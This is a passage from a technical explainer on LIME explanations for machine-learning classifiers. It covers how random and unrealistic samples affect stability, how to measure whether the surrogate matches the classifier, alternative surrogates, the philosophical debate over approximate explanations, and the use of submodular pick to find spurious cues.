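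Training does little to constrain a classifier's output on unrealistic samples. The output for the 110-kilogram six-year-old in the earlier example may be arbitrary, yet it helps determine the coefficients. Lin and colleagues note that two classifiers that agree on every realistic input can therefore get different explanations. Burger observes that someone testing a classifier's robustness may want unusual inputs. But a bank explaining how its classifier treats plausible applicants should not base the explanation on impossible ones.

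How widely the samples spread also matters, even if each one is plausible. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six groups using the first three features, and each group had its own labelling rule based on three of the eight. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group. In several groups, LIME mostly chose the features that separate the groups and missed those that determine the label within the group. When they made the sampling ten times narrower for one of these points, LIME picked out the three features in the local rule. The wider samples had crossed into other groups, where other rules applied, so the explanation was reasonable for the data as a whole but wrong for that point.

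### Chance in the draw

Two runs of LIME with the same settings use different random samples, so their coefficients differ. If the kernel is wide and each part is present in half of the n samples, a coefficient is the difference between two averages of n/2 outputs each. Its standard error is about 2s/√n, where s is the typical gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate's. For an image with 1,000 samples and s = 0.3, the standard error is about 0.02, so two patches with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.06 could easily swap ranks in the next run. Quadrupling the number of samples to 4,000 would halve the error to about 0.01.

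The convergence theorems are less useful for choosing a number of samples. Garreau and von Luxburg give a formula for how many samples are enough to bring the coefficients within a chosen distance of their limits with a chosen probability. For a table with ten features and default settings, a distance of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, it gives more than 10²⁰ samples, but real runs need far fewer. In their experiments with linear models of 10 and 20 features, the coefficients from 100 runs with 5,000 samples per run clustered around the predicted values. For text, the bound of Mardaoui and Garreau grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so a text with twice as many distinct words needs about 500 times as many samples for the same guarantee. Both bounds also rise steeply as the kernel narrows. Users therefore have to test whether 5,000 samples are enough for a particular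 input.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish this sampling noise from uncertainty due to the choice of settings, such as the spread of the samples, and from variation in how credible a classifier looks from one input to the next. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, and it got 92% of test posts right. For one post, LIME selected the sensible-looking words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in all 100 runs. For another, it selected mostly uninformative words. This difference need not be an error in LIME, since the classifier may use good clues in one post and poor ones in the other.

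Burger compared the effect of chance with that of the sampler, using a random forest trained on the six Adult features. For each of 250 people, a reference explanation used 1,500 samples drawn from the records of the 150 most similar people in the training data. Further explanations used a new draw from the same records, versions with shuffled columns, or LIME's own sampler. Shuffling keeps each feature's values but breaks up their combinations. The table shows how often the feature with the largest coefficient differed from the one in the reference explanation.

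| Samples | Top feature changed | Unusual samples |
|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same records | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| Category columns shuffled | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 35.9% |

Chance alone changed the top feature for one person in twelve. The 90% for LIME's own sampler is much harder to interpret, because this sampler differs from the reference in several ways. It covers the whole population instead of 150 similar people, it draws numbers from bell curves, and it ignores which values occur together. Shuffling had a much smaller effect, which suggests that odd combinations of values are not the main reason for the 90%. But shuffling the records of 150 similar people produces fewer odd combinations than mixing a whole population would, so the experiment does not rule them out as the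 main reason.

In the four versions that used real records, shuffled or not, the surrogates matched the classifier about equally well on held-out people, even though their top features often differed. Burger concludes that two surrogates with different coefficients can imitate a classifier similarly well, and that neither set is necessarily wrong. The match was clearly worse with LIME's own sampler.

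### A procedure for testing stability

Researchers quantify stability in several ways. Zhang and colleagues count how often each feature appears among the top few over repeated runs. Visani and colleagues use two indices from their earlier work, both between 0 and 1. The Variables Stability Index measures whether repeated runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature's coefficients agree statistically from run to run. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a little noise to the input and compare the top five features before and after. They divide the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, a ratio known as the Jaccard index. If the lists share four features, the index is 4/6, or 0.67.

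These numbers are useful for comparing methods, but an average can hide the reversal of one important coefficient. For a single explanation, it is better to look at the individual features:

1. Run LIME on the same input at least 20 times with different random seeds. For each feature, note the range of its coefficients, its sign, and how often it is among the top features. If the order of the important features changes from run to run, increase the number of samples and try again.

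2. Repeat this at several kernel widths, for instance from a quarter of the default to four times the default. At narrow widths, use more samples and a regression without the ridge penalty. Otherwise chance or shrinkage may look like an effect of the width.

3. Change the way LIME creates samples. For tables, try resampling real records that are close to the input, and check LIME's own samples for impossible values. For images, try another replacement colour.

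4. Change the input slightly and explain it again. Repeated runs on the same input cannot reveal jumps at the edges of LIME's value ranges.

5. Report the settings along with every change of sign or rank among the important features. If a sign changes with the kernel width, run the classifier on the input without that feature and report the result.

The jumps in step 4 can be large. In the earlier loan example, an applicant in the second-lowest income range had an income coefficient of −0.13. If a slightly higher income moves the applicant into the next range, the coefficient becomes 4/3 × (0.5 − 0.4) = +0.13, even if the classifier's output has hardly changed. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that these borders between ranges may explain some of the instability that earlier researchers observed in LIME.

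For "not good", a fair report would include the range of each word's coefficient across all widths, which is −0.4 to −0.7 for "not" and +0.1 to −0.2 for "good". It would also include the effect of deleting "good" from this text, which raises the probability of "positive" from 0.2 to 0.4. This is longer than a bar chart with two bars, but it would stop a reader from concluding that "good" makes this text more positive.

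### Remedies and their costs

The easiest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix the random seed, so that the software draws the same samples every time. This is useful for record-keeping, but it only hides the effect of chance, because a different seed might have ranked another feature first. Drawing more samples reduces the effect but requires more queries to the classifier. DLIME, a deterministic variant, avoids random sampling by using a clustering method to select nearby training records. Visani and colleagues warn that its surrogate may approximate the classifier poorly where training records are scarce. DLIME also needs access to training data, which someone examining a vendor's classifier may not have.

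OptiLIME, by Visani and colleagues, chooses the kernel width automatically to balance fit against stability. A straight line fits a short stretch of a curve better than a long one, so a narrow kernel gives a closer fit. But the estimate of a line's slope is noisier when the points lie close together, so a narrow kernel also makes the coefficients less stable. The user sets a target for R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that still reaches it. The two-word example shows the gain in fit from a narrower kernel, with R² rising from 0.65 at q = 1 to 0.88 at q = 0.2.

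A test of OptiLIME used a model that predicts the risk of death based on 79 features, with data on 14,407 people from a US health survey. The target was set at 0.9. For a 65-year-old, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk, and for a 49-year-old it added 0.79. The model was apparently less linear around the younger person, so OptiLIME needed a narrower kernel, and the stability indices were lower. The search took about two minutes per explanation on a laptop. The test covered only two people, and the target of 0.9 is a judgement. A kernel that reaches it may still cover a neighbourhood that is too wide or too narrow for the user's question.

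Standard LIME samples widely and then gives distant samples little weight, which wastes many of its queries when the kernel is narrow. GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, moves the kernel into the sampling step, so it draws nearby samples more often and the samples need less weighting afterwards. Khadka and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 combinations of six datasets and three types of neural network. GLIME's explanations were slightly more stable, with an average Jaccard index of 0.90 compared with 0.88 for LIME, but they fit no better, as both methods had an average R² of 0.50.

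The same comparison included CALIME, which is designed to make samples more realistic by preserving causal relationships between features. Its average R² was higher, at 0.61, but its Jaccard index was only 0.44, so more realistic samples do not automatically make an explanation more stable. CALIME also needs a reference dataset and took 52 to 65 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

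Khadka and colleagues' own method, ABLE, looks for the classifier's decision boundary, where its predicted class changes. It starts with 150 points close to the input. For each point, it uses an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that gives the point a different class. It then searches in a similar way from the altered point back to the original class. The two searches give 150 pairs of points, with one point of each pair on each side of the boundary. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to these 300 points.

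The best-fitting version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.91, and the most stable version had a Jaccard index of 0.93. Three of the four versions use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input and normally require access to the model's internals. The fourth needs only the classifier's outputs. It had an average R² of 0.83, was about as stable as GLIME, and took two to four seconds per explanation.

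The figures for fit are not directly comparable, because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points lay within a small radius of the input, where a simple surrogate has less variation to reproduce. Unlike LIME, ABLE describes the nearest part of the decision boundary, which may be far from an input that the classifier labels with high confidence. This suits a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would have led to approval, but it is less useful for explaining why a probability is 0.97 instead of 0.90.

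### Why a repeatable explanation can still be wrong

An explanation can easily be stable without being accurate. A program that named the same five features for every input would have a perfect Jaccard index. LIME came close to this in one of Khadka and colleagues' 18 combinations, a neural network trained on credit data. Its top five features stayed the same after small changes to the input (stability 1.00), but the surrogate reproduced less than half of the variation in the network's outputs (R² = 0.39).

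Zhang and colleagues may have put too much trust in consistency. They also examined a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs, LIME kept selecting the same features, including race and age, for two people rated "high risk". They considered the explanations trustworthy because the selection varied little between runs and was the same for both people. But in their experiment with artificial data, LIME had repeatedly favoured the features that separate the groups over those that mattered locally. Consistent results are good evidence that chance had little influence on the explanation, but much weaker evidence that it describes the model correctly. In this case, even a correct explanation would describe only the imitation of COMPAS.

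Taking more samples does not solve this problem, because the values the coefficients converge to still depend on the kernel, the sampler and the parts. The two-word example involves no randomness, since the fit uses every possible version of the text. With equal weights, every repetition of the fit gives "good" a coefficient of +0.1, even though the word lowers the probability in this text.

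## How to check that the surrogate matches the classifier

Comparing the surrogate's output with the classifier's would have exposed the problem with the equal-weights fit for "not good". For the full text, the surrogate returns 0.65 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.35, while the classifier returns 0.2. The surrogate is off by 0.15, more than the coefficient of "good".

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is the agreement between the two models' outputs on a stated set of inputs. Burger measures the lack of it with an average:

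D(g, f) = average of (g(z) − f(z))² over inputs z from a stated distribution

As before, f is the classifier and g the surrogate. The calculation needs only queries to both models. It ignores the correct labels, so a surrogate that copies the classifier's mistakes gets a good score. For the two-word example, the four possible texts can serve as the stated inputs:

| Text | Classifier | Surrogate | Difference |
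|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.2 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 |

The mean squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is 0.15. The RMSE is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the probabilities.

Whether 0.15 is a large error depends on how much the classifier's output varies. R² takes this into account by comparing the surrogate's squared errors with those of a constant guess, the classifier's mean output (here 0.5):

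R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − mean of f)² = 1 − 0.09/0.26 = 0.65

An R² of 1 means exact agreement, 0 means the surrogate does no better than the constant, and a negative value means it does worse. R² can be low even when the surrogate's errors are small, if the classifier's output barely changes. For example, if all the outputs lie between 0.97 and 0.99, an error of 0.01 hardly matters, yet R² could be close to zero. It is best to report both R² and the RMSE.

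Changing the set of inputs can change the score greatly. With q = 0.2, where each deleted word divides a text's weight by five, the fit gives an intercept of 0.92 and coefficients of −0.6 for "not" and −0.1 for "good". This surrogate returns 0.22 for "not good", close to the classifier's 0.2, but it returns 0.92 for the empty text, where the classifier returns 0.5. Its R² is 0.88 if the four texts have the kernel's weights, which measures the fit close to "not good", but only 0.28 if they count equally, which measures the fit over all four texts.

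Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits the classifier on the perturbed samples and showing the estimate to the user. The LIME package stores a weighted R² with each explanation, along with the surrogate's output for the original input, but its usual bar charts leave out the R². The package also calculates R² on the samples used to fit the surrogate, which makes the fit look better than it is. This bias is small with 5,000 samples and ten coefficients, but larger with few samples or a more flexible surrogate. Burger therefore recommends scoring the surrogate on new samples.

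### Why a close match can still give the wrong reason

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the classifier's output depends on, or how the classifier computes it. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's, though many papers, including the one that introduced LIME, use "faithful" for both properties. A surrogate with high fidelity can still be wrong about the reasons for the classifier's outputs.

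In the breast tumour data mentioned earlier, for example, the radius and perimeter of the cells are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose a classifier uses only the radius. A surrogate that uses only the perimeter would match it almost perfectly on real tumours, but the explanation would be wrong about which measurement the classifier uses. To find the mistake, a user would have to change one measurement and hold the other fixed, which creates a cell that could hardly exist.

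LIME's sampler for tables draws each feature separately, so it varies closely linked features independently. This produces unrealistic samples, which cause problems elsewhere but are useful here for showing which of two linked features the classifier uses. Realistic inputs may not show this, but they are the right ones for measuring how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's behaviour in practice.

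### Tests on classifiers that people can read

The most direct way to test faithfulness is to explain a classifier whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to label the reviews positive or negative, and restricted them so that no prediction used more than ten words. They then used LIME to identify these words from the classifiers' outputs alone, with 15,000 samples and at most ten words per explanation. On average, LIME found over 90% of the words that the classifiers used.

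A simpler method, which removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed, did much worse on the decision trees. Removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction, because the word may matter only in combination with others. LIME removes many words at once, so it is more likely to detect such words.

The test was a reasonable first check of a new method, but it covered only part of what a reader takes from an explanation. The recall score measures how many of the relevant words appear in the explanation. Irrelevant words don't lower it, and neither do coefficients with the wrong sign or size. If a prediction depended on four words, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones would get a perfect score. Both classifiers were also far simpler than the models people usually need LIME to explain.

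Mathematical analysis can cover whole families of classifiers rather than individual ones. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, on tabular data, LIME gives zero weight to features the classifier does not use and, when the classifier is linear, gives weights proportional to its coefficients. Both results assume numerical features, many samples, no limit on the number of features in the explanation, and an input within the range of the training data.

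"Proportional" does not mean that the ranking of the features survives. The factor for each feature is the average value in the input's range minus the mean of the averages in the other ranges. Suppose a classifier adds 0.1 for each unit of two features, A and B, and the four ranges of both have averages of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An input in the top range for A and the second-highest for B gets these coefficients:

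A: 0.1 × (4 − (1 + 2 + 3)/3) = 0.20

B: 0.1 × (3 − (1 + 2 + 4)/3) = 0.07

The classifier weights A and B equally, but LIME's coefficient for A is three times as large as its coefficient for B because this input's value of A is further from the rest of the data. That difference is sensible to report for one input, but it doesn't mean the classifier gives A more weight in general.

The proof that unused features get zero weight assumes that LIME samples each feature independently. If a user replaces LIME's samples with real records, as recommended in the stability tests above, the proof no longer applies. A feature that the classifier doesn't use can then get some of the weight of a correlated feature that it does use, especially if a linear model fits the classifier badly.

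### Artefacts with tree-like classifiers

Garreau and von Luxburg also found that LIME can give misleading results for classifiers that divide the data into rectangular regions and give each region its own output, as decision trees and random forests do.

For example, a fraud detector might use two features, the amount of a payment and the hour of the day. LIME divides each into four ranges, which makes 16 combinations. The detector returns 1 when the amount and the hour are both in their highest ranges, and 0 for the other 15 combinations. If a customer makes a very large payment early in the morning, the detector returns 0, as it would for any other amount at that hour.

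For a very wide kernel, the formula for table coefficients uses the mean output when a feature stays in its range and the overall mean, which is 1/16. When the amount is in the top range, one of the four hour ranges triggers the detector, so the mean output is 1/4. When the hour is early, the mean output is 0.

amount: 4/3 × (1/4 − 1/16) = +0.25

hour: 4/3 × (0 − 1/16) = −0.08

The explanation therefore presents the large amount as strong evidence of fraud, although the amount makes no difference at this hour. Narrowing the kernel to the package's default width hardly helps, since it still gives +0.23. The payment's distance from the hours that trigger the detector doesn't matter either. The kernel doesn't measure how far a feature has moved outside its range, so a payment made just before the last range would get the same explanation.

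Garreau and von Luxburg produced this artefact with a tree trained on data with a single bump. At two points far from the bump, where the tree's output was flat, one feature still had a large coefficient because its value was in line with the bump. They found the same problem with Gaussian kernel models, which add up smooth bumps. They expect it to be less visible with many features, because such alignments become rarer. They suggest basing the kernel on actual distances.

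A fidelity check would have given a warning in the fraud example. With the wide kernel, the surrogate returns 0.19 for the morning payment instead of 0, and its R² over the 16 combinations is only 0.22.

### When a good average hides a bad fit

Fidelity scores are usually averages over a neighbourhood, and most of that neighbourhood may be some distance from the input being explained. To test how much this matters, Burger trained a small neural network to separate two classes of artificial data that formed interlocking half-moons on a plane. Burger then picked 50 points near the network's decision boundary, where it gave each class a probability of about 0.5.

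For each point, Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs on 3,000 samples from a bell curve centred on the point, with a spread of 1 in each direction. These surrogates used the two coordinates directly and were not produced by LIME. Another 4,500 samples served as the test set. The table shows the results by distance from the point. Skill, like R², compares the surrogate with a constant guess, here the network's mean output on the fitting samples.

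| Distance from the point | Share of test samples | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The error close to the points was twice the overall error. At the points themselves, the surrogates missed the network's probability by 0.19 on average. Burger got almost the same errors when he repeated the experiment with a different way of fitting the surrogates.

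The overall error is the average of the three regional errors, weighted by each region's share of the samples:

0.043 × 0.109 + 0.174 × 0.084 + 0.783 × 0.044 ≈ 0.054

Because the close region contributes so little to the overall error, its own error could double and the overall figure would rise only from 0.054 to about 0.058. The far region is also easier to fit, because the network's probabilities there are mostly close to 0 or 1, which a logistic curve can match. Near the boundary, the fit is harder because the probability changes quickly and the boundary bends.

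With more features, even fewer samples land close to the point. With two features, about one sample in 23 lands within 0.3 of it. With ten features and the same spread, fewer than one in 500 million would. A user who wants to measure the surrogate's fit near an input therefore has to create test samples there.

Burger chose difficult points, so the gap may be smaller for an input well inside one class. But people often want explanations for borderline cases, such as a loan application that narrowly failed. Burger did use LIME's fitting procedure in the census experiment described earlier, on 250 people not selected for being borderline. With LIME's own sampler, the surrogate's output for the person it was explaining was off by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when the samples came from records of similar people. On the 50 most similar held-out people, 18% of its outputs were below 0 or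 above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

### Checking a single explanation

The quickest check is to compare the surrogate's output with the classifier's at the input being explained. For tabular data, some mismatch is unavoidable because inputs whose values fall in the same ranges share one surrogate. A large mismatch is still a reason to distrust the explanation.

The user can then draw two sets of fresh samples, one very close to the input and one from the wider neighbourhood, and report the RMSE and R² for each. For text, the close set could contain every version of the input with one or two words removed. For tabular data, it could contain real records that differ only slightly from the input. If the explanation is meant to describe plausible cases, the test inputs should be plausible too.

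Finally, a user can test the surrogate's most important predictions one at a time by deleting a word and comparing the predicted change in the classifier's output with the actual change. In "not good", the equal-weights surrogate gets the direction of the change wrong for "good". For "not", it predicts a rise of 0.4 and the output rises by 0.7, so the direction is right but the size is wrong. This test takes one query per word and can reveal errors even when R² is fairly high.

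Burger argues that no universal threshold separates good fidelity from bad, because the acceptable error depends on what is at stake. Comparing the error with the size of the coefficients gives a rough guide. If the surrogate is typically off by 0.15, a coefficient of 0.1 is weak evidence about this input. Larger coefficients can also mislead, as the fraud detector showed, so the important ones still need a direct test.

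### Surrogates that are not straight lines

If a linear surrogate fits badly, a user can try a more flexible one. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) propose HF-LIME, which uses a surrogate made of straight segments that join at bends. It builds these segments from hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to t and then rises in a straight line. HF-LIME also draws its samples directly from a ball around the input.

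Across five datasets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's RMSE was on average 65% lower than LIME's. Much of this improvement came from better sampling, which doesn't make the surrogate harder to read. An older method called LEMON, which combines the same ball sampling with a linear surrogate, had already reduced LIME's error by 47%. HF-LIME, which uses hinges instead, had an error 32% lower than LEMON's.

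For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, with LIME's default kernel width, LIME's average RMSE was 0.985, compared with 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.228 for LEMON. Always guessing 0.5 would give an RMSE of at most 0.5, so LIME's surrogate must often have returned values far outside the range of probabilities. The test samples came from the same kind of ball that HF-LIME and LEMON used for fitting, which favoured those two methods. Of the two, LEMON's linear surrogate was more accurate than HF-LIME's flexible one.

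Shrestha and colleagues consider hinge functions about as readable as a linear model, but they did not test this on readers. Suppose a surrogate for loan approval contains these two terms, with income in thousands:

0.02 × max(0, income − 30) − 0.02 × max(0, income − 50)

Together they mean the probability of approval rises by 0.02 for every extra thousand of income between 30 and 50 thousand, then stays level. Showing this takes a small graph rather than a single bar. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the hinges for a feature into one number. If it adds them, the result here is 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, and income seems not to matter even for an applicant who earns 40 thousand.

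Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a tree as the surrogate. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the samples, then replace its sharp splits with gradual ones and adjust the whole tree to match the classifier more closely. They tested this on a neural network classifier with four hidden layers. The table gives the R² of three surrogates on selected datasets and the average over all eight. The last two columns show stability, measured as the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs. A value of 1 means the features had the same relative weights in every run.

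| Dataset | R², linear | R², ordinary tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Average of eight | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

On California Housing, the ordinary tree provided most of the improvement. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate fitted best, which is a reason to try it first. On Digits, the neural tree had a better R² but less consistent explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but that is little help to someone who runs the method once and cannot tell whether they found it.

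They also argue that readers can still follow a path through the tree from the first split to the final output. But with gradual splits, an input goes partly down both branches, so a single path gives only part of the calculation. An ordinary tree is easier to follow, and on these datasets it already fitted better than the linear model on average.

### Combinations of words and sentences

A more modest change is to keep the linear surrogate and add terms for combinations of parts. In the two-word example, one extra term for "not" and "good" occurring together is enough for a perfect fit:

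g = 0.5 − 0.1 × not + 0.4 × good − 0.6 × (not and good)

This is also a better explanation than the two original bars. "Good" alone raises the output by 0.4, but combining it with "not" takes away 0.6. However, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A text with 30 different words has 435 pairs, most of them irrelevant.

Combinations matter especially for language models, whose answers often depend on several sentences in a prompt. To measure the fidelity of a sentence-level surrogate, such as the energy-based one mentioned earlier, the user has to turn the model's text into a number. One option is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer after some sentences are removed from the prompt. Comparing newly generated answers is less precise, because their wording often varies partly at random, and no surrogate can predict the random part.

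Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Ben is Anna's son" and "Ben lives in Oslo", and the question "Where does Anna's son live?" The model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.9 if both sentences are present and 0.1 otherwise. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations with equal weights gives each sentence a coefficient of 0.4 and has an R² of 0.67. It wrongly implies that either sentence would help without the other, and it predicts an impossible probability of −0.1 when both are missing. A surrogate with a single term of 0.8 for the pair fits exactly. Its explanation, that "Oslo" is likely only when both sentences are present, is no harder to read than two separate bars.

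In this example, the more faithful explanation is just as easy to read. A longer prompt makes the search harder, since 20 sentences form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Finding the few that matter takes more queries, and an explanation with dozens of overlapping groups would be too hard to follow to be useful.

### Whether an inexact model can explain

Even a good surrogate will disagree with the classifier on some inputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that if an explanation is wrong about the model on some inputs, readers cannot trust it on the others, so developers should use a readable model from the start. She also argues that this need not reduce accuracy, because decision trees and linear models often perform as well as black boxes.

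Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out the strongest version of this objection. It holds that a surrogate computes a different function from the classifier and doesn't reproduce its outputs perfectly. An explanation with both defects probably gives people no significant understanding of the classifier, so surrogate explanations don't give significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both defects but denies that these rule out understanding.

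The reply draws a comparison with science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the false assumption that its molecules do not interact. A more accurate equation accounts for the interactions, but a student who learns the simpler law still understands something real about gases. On Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use the causal information in that explanation. For a LIME explanation, that would include knowing how changing the input would affect the classifier's output.

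Fleisher says that useful falsehoods in science make a model simpler, signal which factors don't matter, and direct attention to one pattern among many. LIME clearly does the first, but it is less clear that it reliably does the other two.

The reader of a LIME explanation can't tell from it why a feature is missing or whether the omission matters. A feature can be missing because the classifier ignores it, because the user limited the explanation to six features, or because its effects cancelled out, as those of "good" did at q = 0.5 in the two-word example. A physicist using the ideal gas law, by contrast, knows that it leaves out the interactions between molecules on purpose, and knows roughly when they are small enough to ignore.

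Fleisher describes LIME as directing attention to small changes in the input, which are the most useful ones for someone such as a loan applicant. LIME does not do this on tabular data, because its sampling and default kernel are both wide.

These problems do not refute Fleisher's general point, but they make it more important to specify how closely the surrogate must fit the classifier. Fleisher asks for a high degree of local faithfulness, meaning that the surrogate gives nearly all the nearby samples the same class as the classifier does. This standard is too weak for claims about what an individual feature does, which require the surrogate to match how the classifier's probabilities change. In the two-word example, if 0.5 or more counts as positive, the equal-weights surrogate gives all four texts the same class as the classifier, but it gets the direction of the effect of deleting "good"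 wrong.

The comparison with gases is also limited because scientists have tested the ideal gas law on many gases and know its limits, whereas LIME builds a new surrogate for every input. One successful explanation is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed. Fleisher says that researchers should judge these surrogates by the same standards as scientific models, including how well they predict, and concedes that many current uses may fall short. He concludes only that no argument of principle rules out success.

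The objection is weaker against local surrogates than against global ones. A readable model that matched a black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary, so global surrogates are bound to be imperfect. A local surrogate could match the classifier very closely around one input without being able to replace it elsewhere. Users can therefore demand a much better fit from LIME than from a simple model of the whole classifier.

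Páez also defends simplified models, but he supports LIME less than his general argument suggests. He compares simplified models to a subway map, which distorts distances but must show the right lines and stations. A simplified model should be as faithful to the original as possible, presented with its limits fully disclosed, and comprehensible to its intended users. Those users need to know where it is reliable and where it fails. A LIME explanation without any measure of fit doesn't meet this requirement, even if the fit is good.

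Páez is mainly concerned with models that approximate how a whole system behaves. He regards LIME as a "functional" device that shows how outputs respond to changed inputs but not how the system works. In his view, a few experiments with changed inputs are a weak basis for generalising, and real understanding of a decision also requires some understanding of the model behind it. A user who accepts this would need a global surrogate or other evidence about the model as well as LIME, even if LIME's surrogate had an R² of 1 around one input.

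How closely the surrogate must match the classifier also depends on who will use the explanation. A developer looking for faults can work with a rough surrogate, because they can check any suspicious feature by querying the classifier directly. A bank that tells an applicant why it refused a loan needs to be right about that applicant. Fleisher points out that if the decision rested on something else, the bank has not given the applicant the explanation it owes. He agrees with Rudin that there is strong reason to use a readable model when it is just as accurate as the black box.

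### Facts about the model and facts about the world

Even a surrogate that fits the classifier perfectly supports conclusions only about the classifier. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. A likely reason is that asthma patients received faster treatment, so fewer of them died. An accurate explanation of this model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk. A developer could use that to find the fault before the model reached a hospital. But a doctor who took it as a medical finding might treat asthma patients less urgently and put them at greater risk.

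## How to look for reliance on the wrong cues

To find a fault like the one in the pneumonia model, a developer has to choose some predictions, explain them with LIME, and compare the explanations with what doctors know about the disease. If a feature looks out of place, the developer then has to test separately whether the classifier really relies on it.

### From a suspicion to a test

A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Some cues are clearly spurious. A hospital's tag in the corner of a hand X-ray has nothing to do with the age of the child's bones, even if that hospital supplied most of the X-rays of young children. Whether other cues are spurious depends on where people will use the classifier. Snow is a reasonable clue to a wolf if every picture comes from the same northern forest, but a poor one if some pictures come from dog owners.

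LIME can reveal a cue only if the cue is present in the input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to explain inputs that contain it, for the class associated with the cue. Even if a tag on an X-ray decides the classification whenever it appears, the explanation of an untagged X-ray could look sensible.

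They also define a "spurious score", which a developer can use to test a suspected cue. The developer takes inputs that lack the cue and that the classifier doesn't already put in the suspected class, adds the cue, and counts how many switch to that class. If 90 of 100 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" after the developer adds the tag, the classifier relies on the tag. If only 3 switch, the tag has little influence on the decisions, regardless of the explanations.

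Very short explanations make wrong cues harder to find, because an explanation limited to six features omits a cue ranked seventh. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that the most faithful explanations worked best for detecting forbidden features, while short ones worked best for predicting a model's output under time pressure.

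### Submodular pick

People have time to read only a few explanations, and ten chosen at random might all show the same three words. The selection algorithm mentioned at the start, which Ribeiro and colleagues call submodular pick, avoids this repetition.

The method starts by explaining every candidate input and collecting the results in a matrix W. Each row is an explanation, each column is a feature, and the entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's coefficient in explanation i, ignoring its sign. In this toy matrix for five newsgroup posts, the entries are simply 1 if a word appears in the explanation and 0 if it does not ("Smith" is the name of someone who posts often):

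| Post | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "Smith" | "Bible" | "church" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For text, the importance of a feature is the square root of its column total:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

"Posting" appears in four explanations and has an importance of √4 = 2. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them, with each feature counted only once.

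Suppose the user has time for two explanations. On its own, post B has the highest coverage, 2 + 1.41 + 1.41 = 4.83, so the method picks it first. Posts A and C would then add nothing, because B already shows all their words. Post D would add 1 for "Smith", and post E would add 2 for "Bible" and "church", so the method picks E second, although E had the lowest coverage at the start.

Picking the best addition at each step is called a greedy algorithm. It avoids comparing every possible set, which would be impractical with 1,000 candidates and a budget of ten because there are more than 10²³ such sets. The algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, which means that the amount an explanation adds never increases as the set grows.

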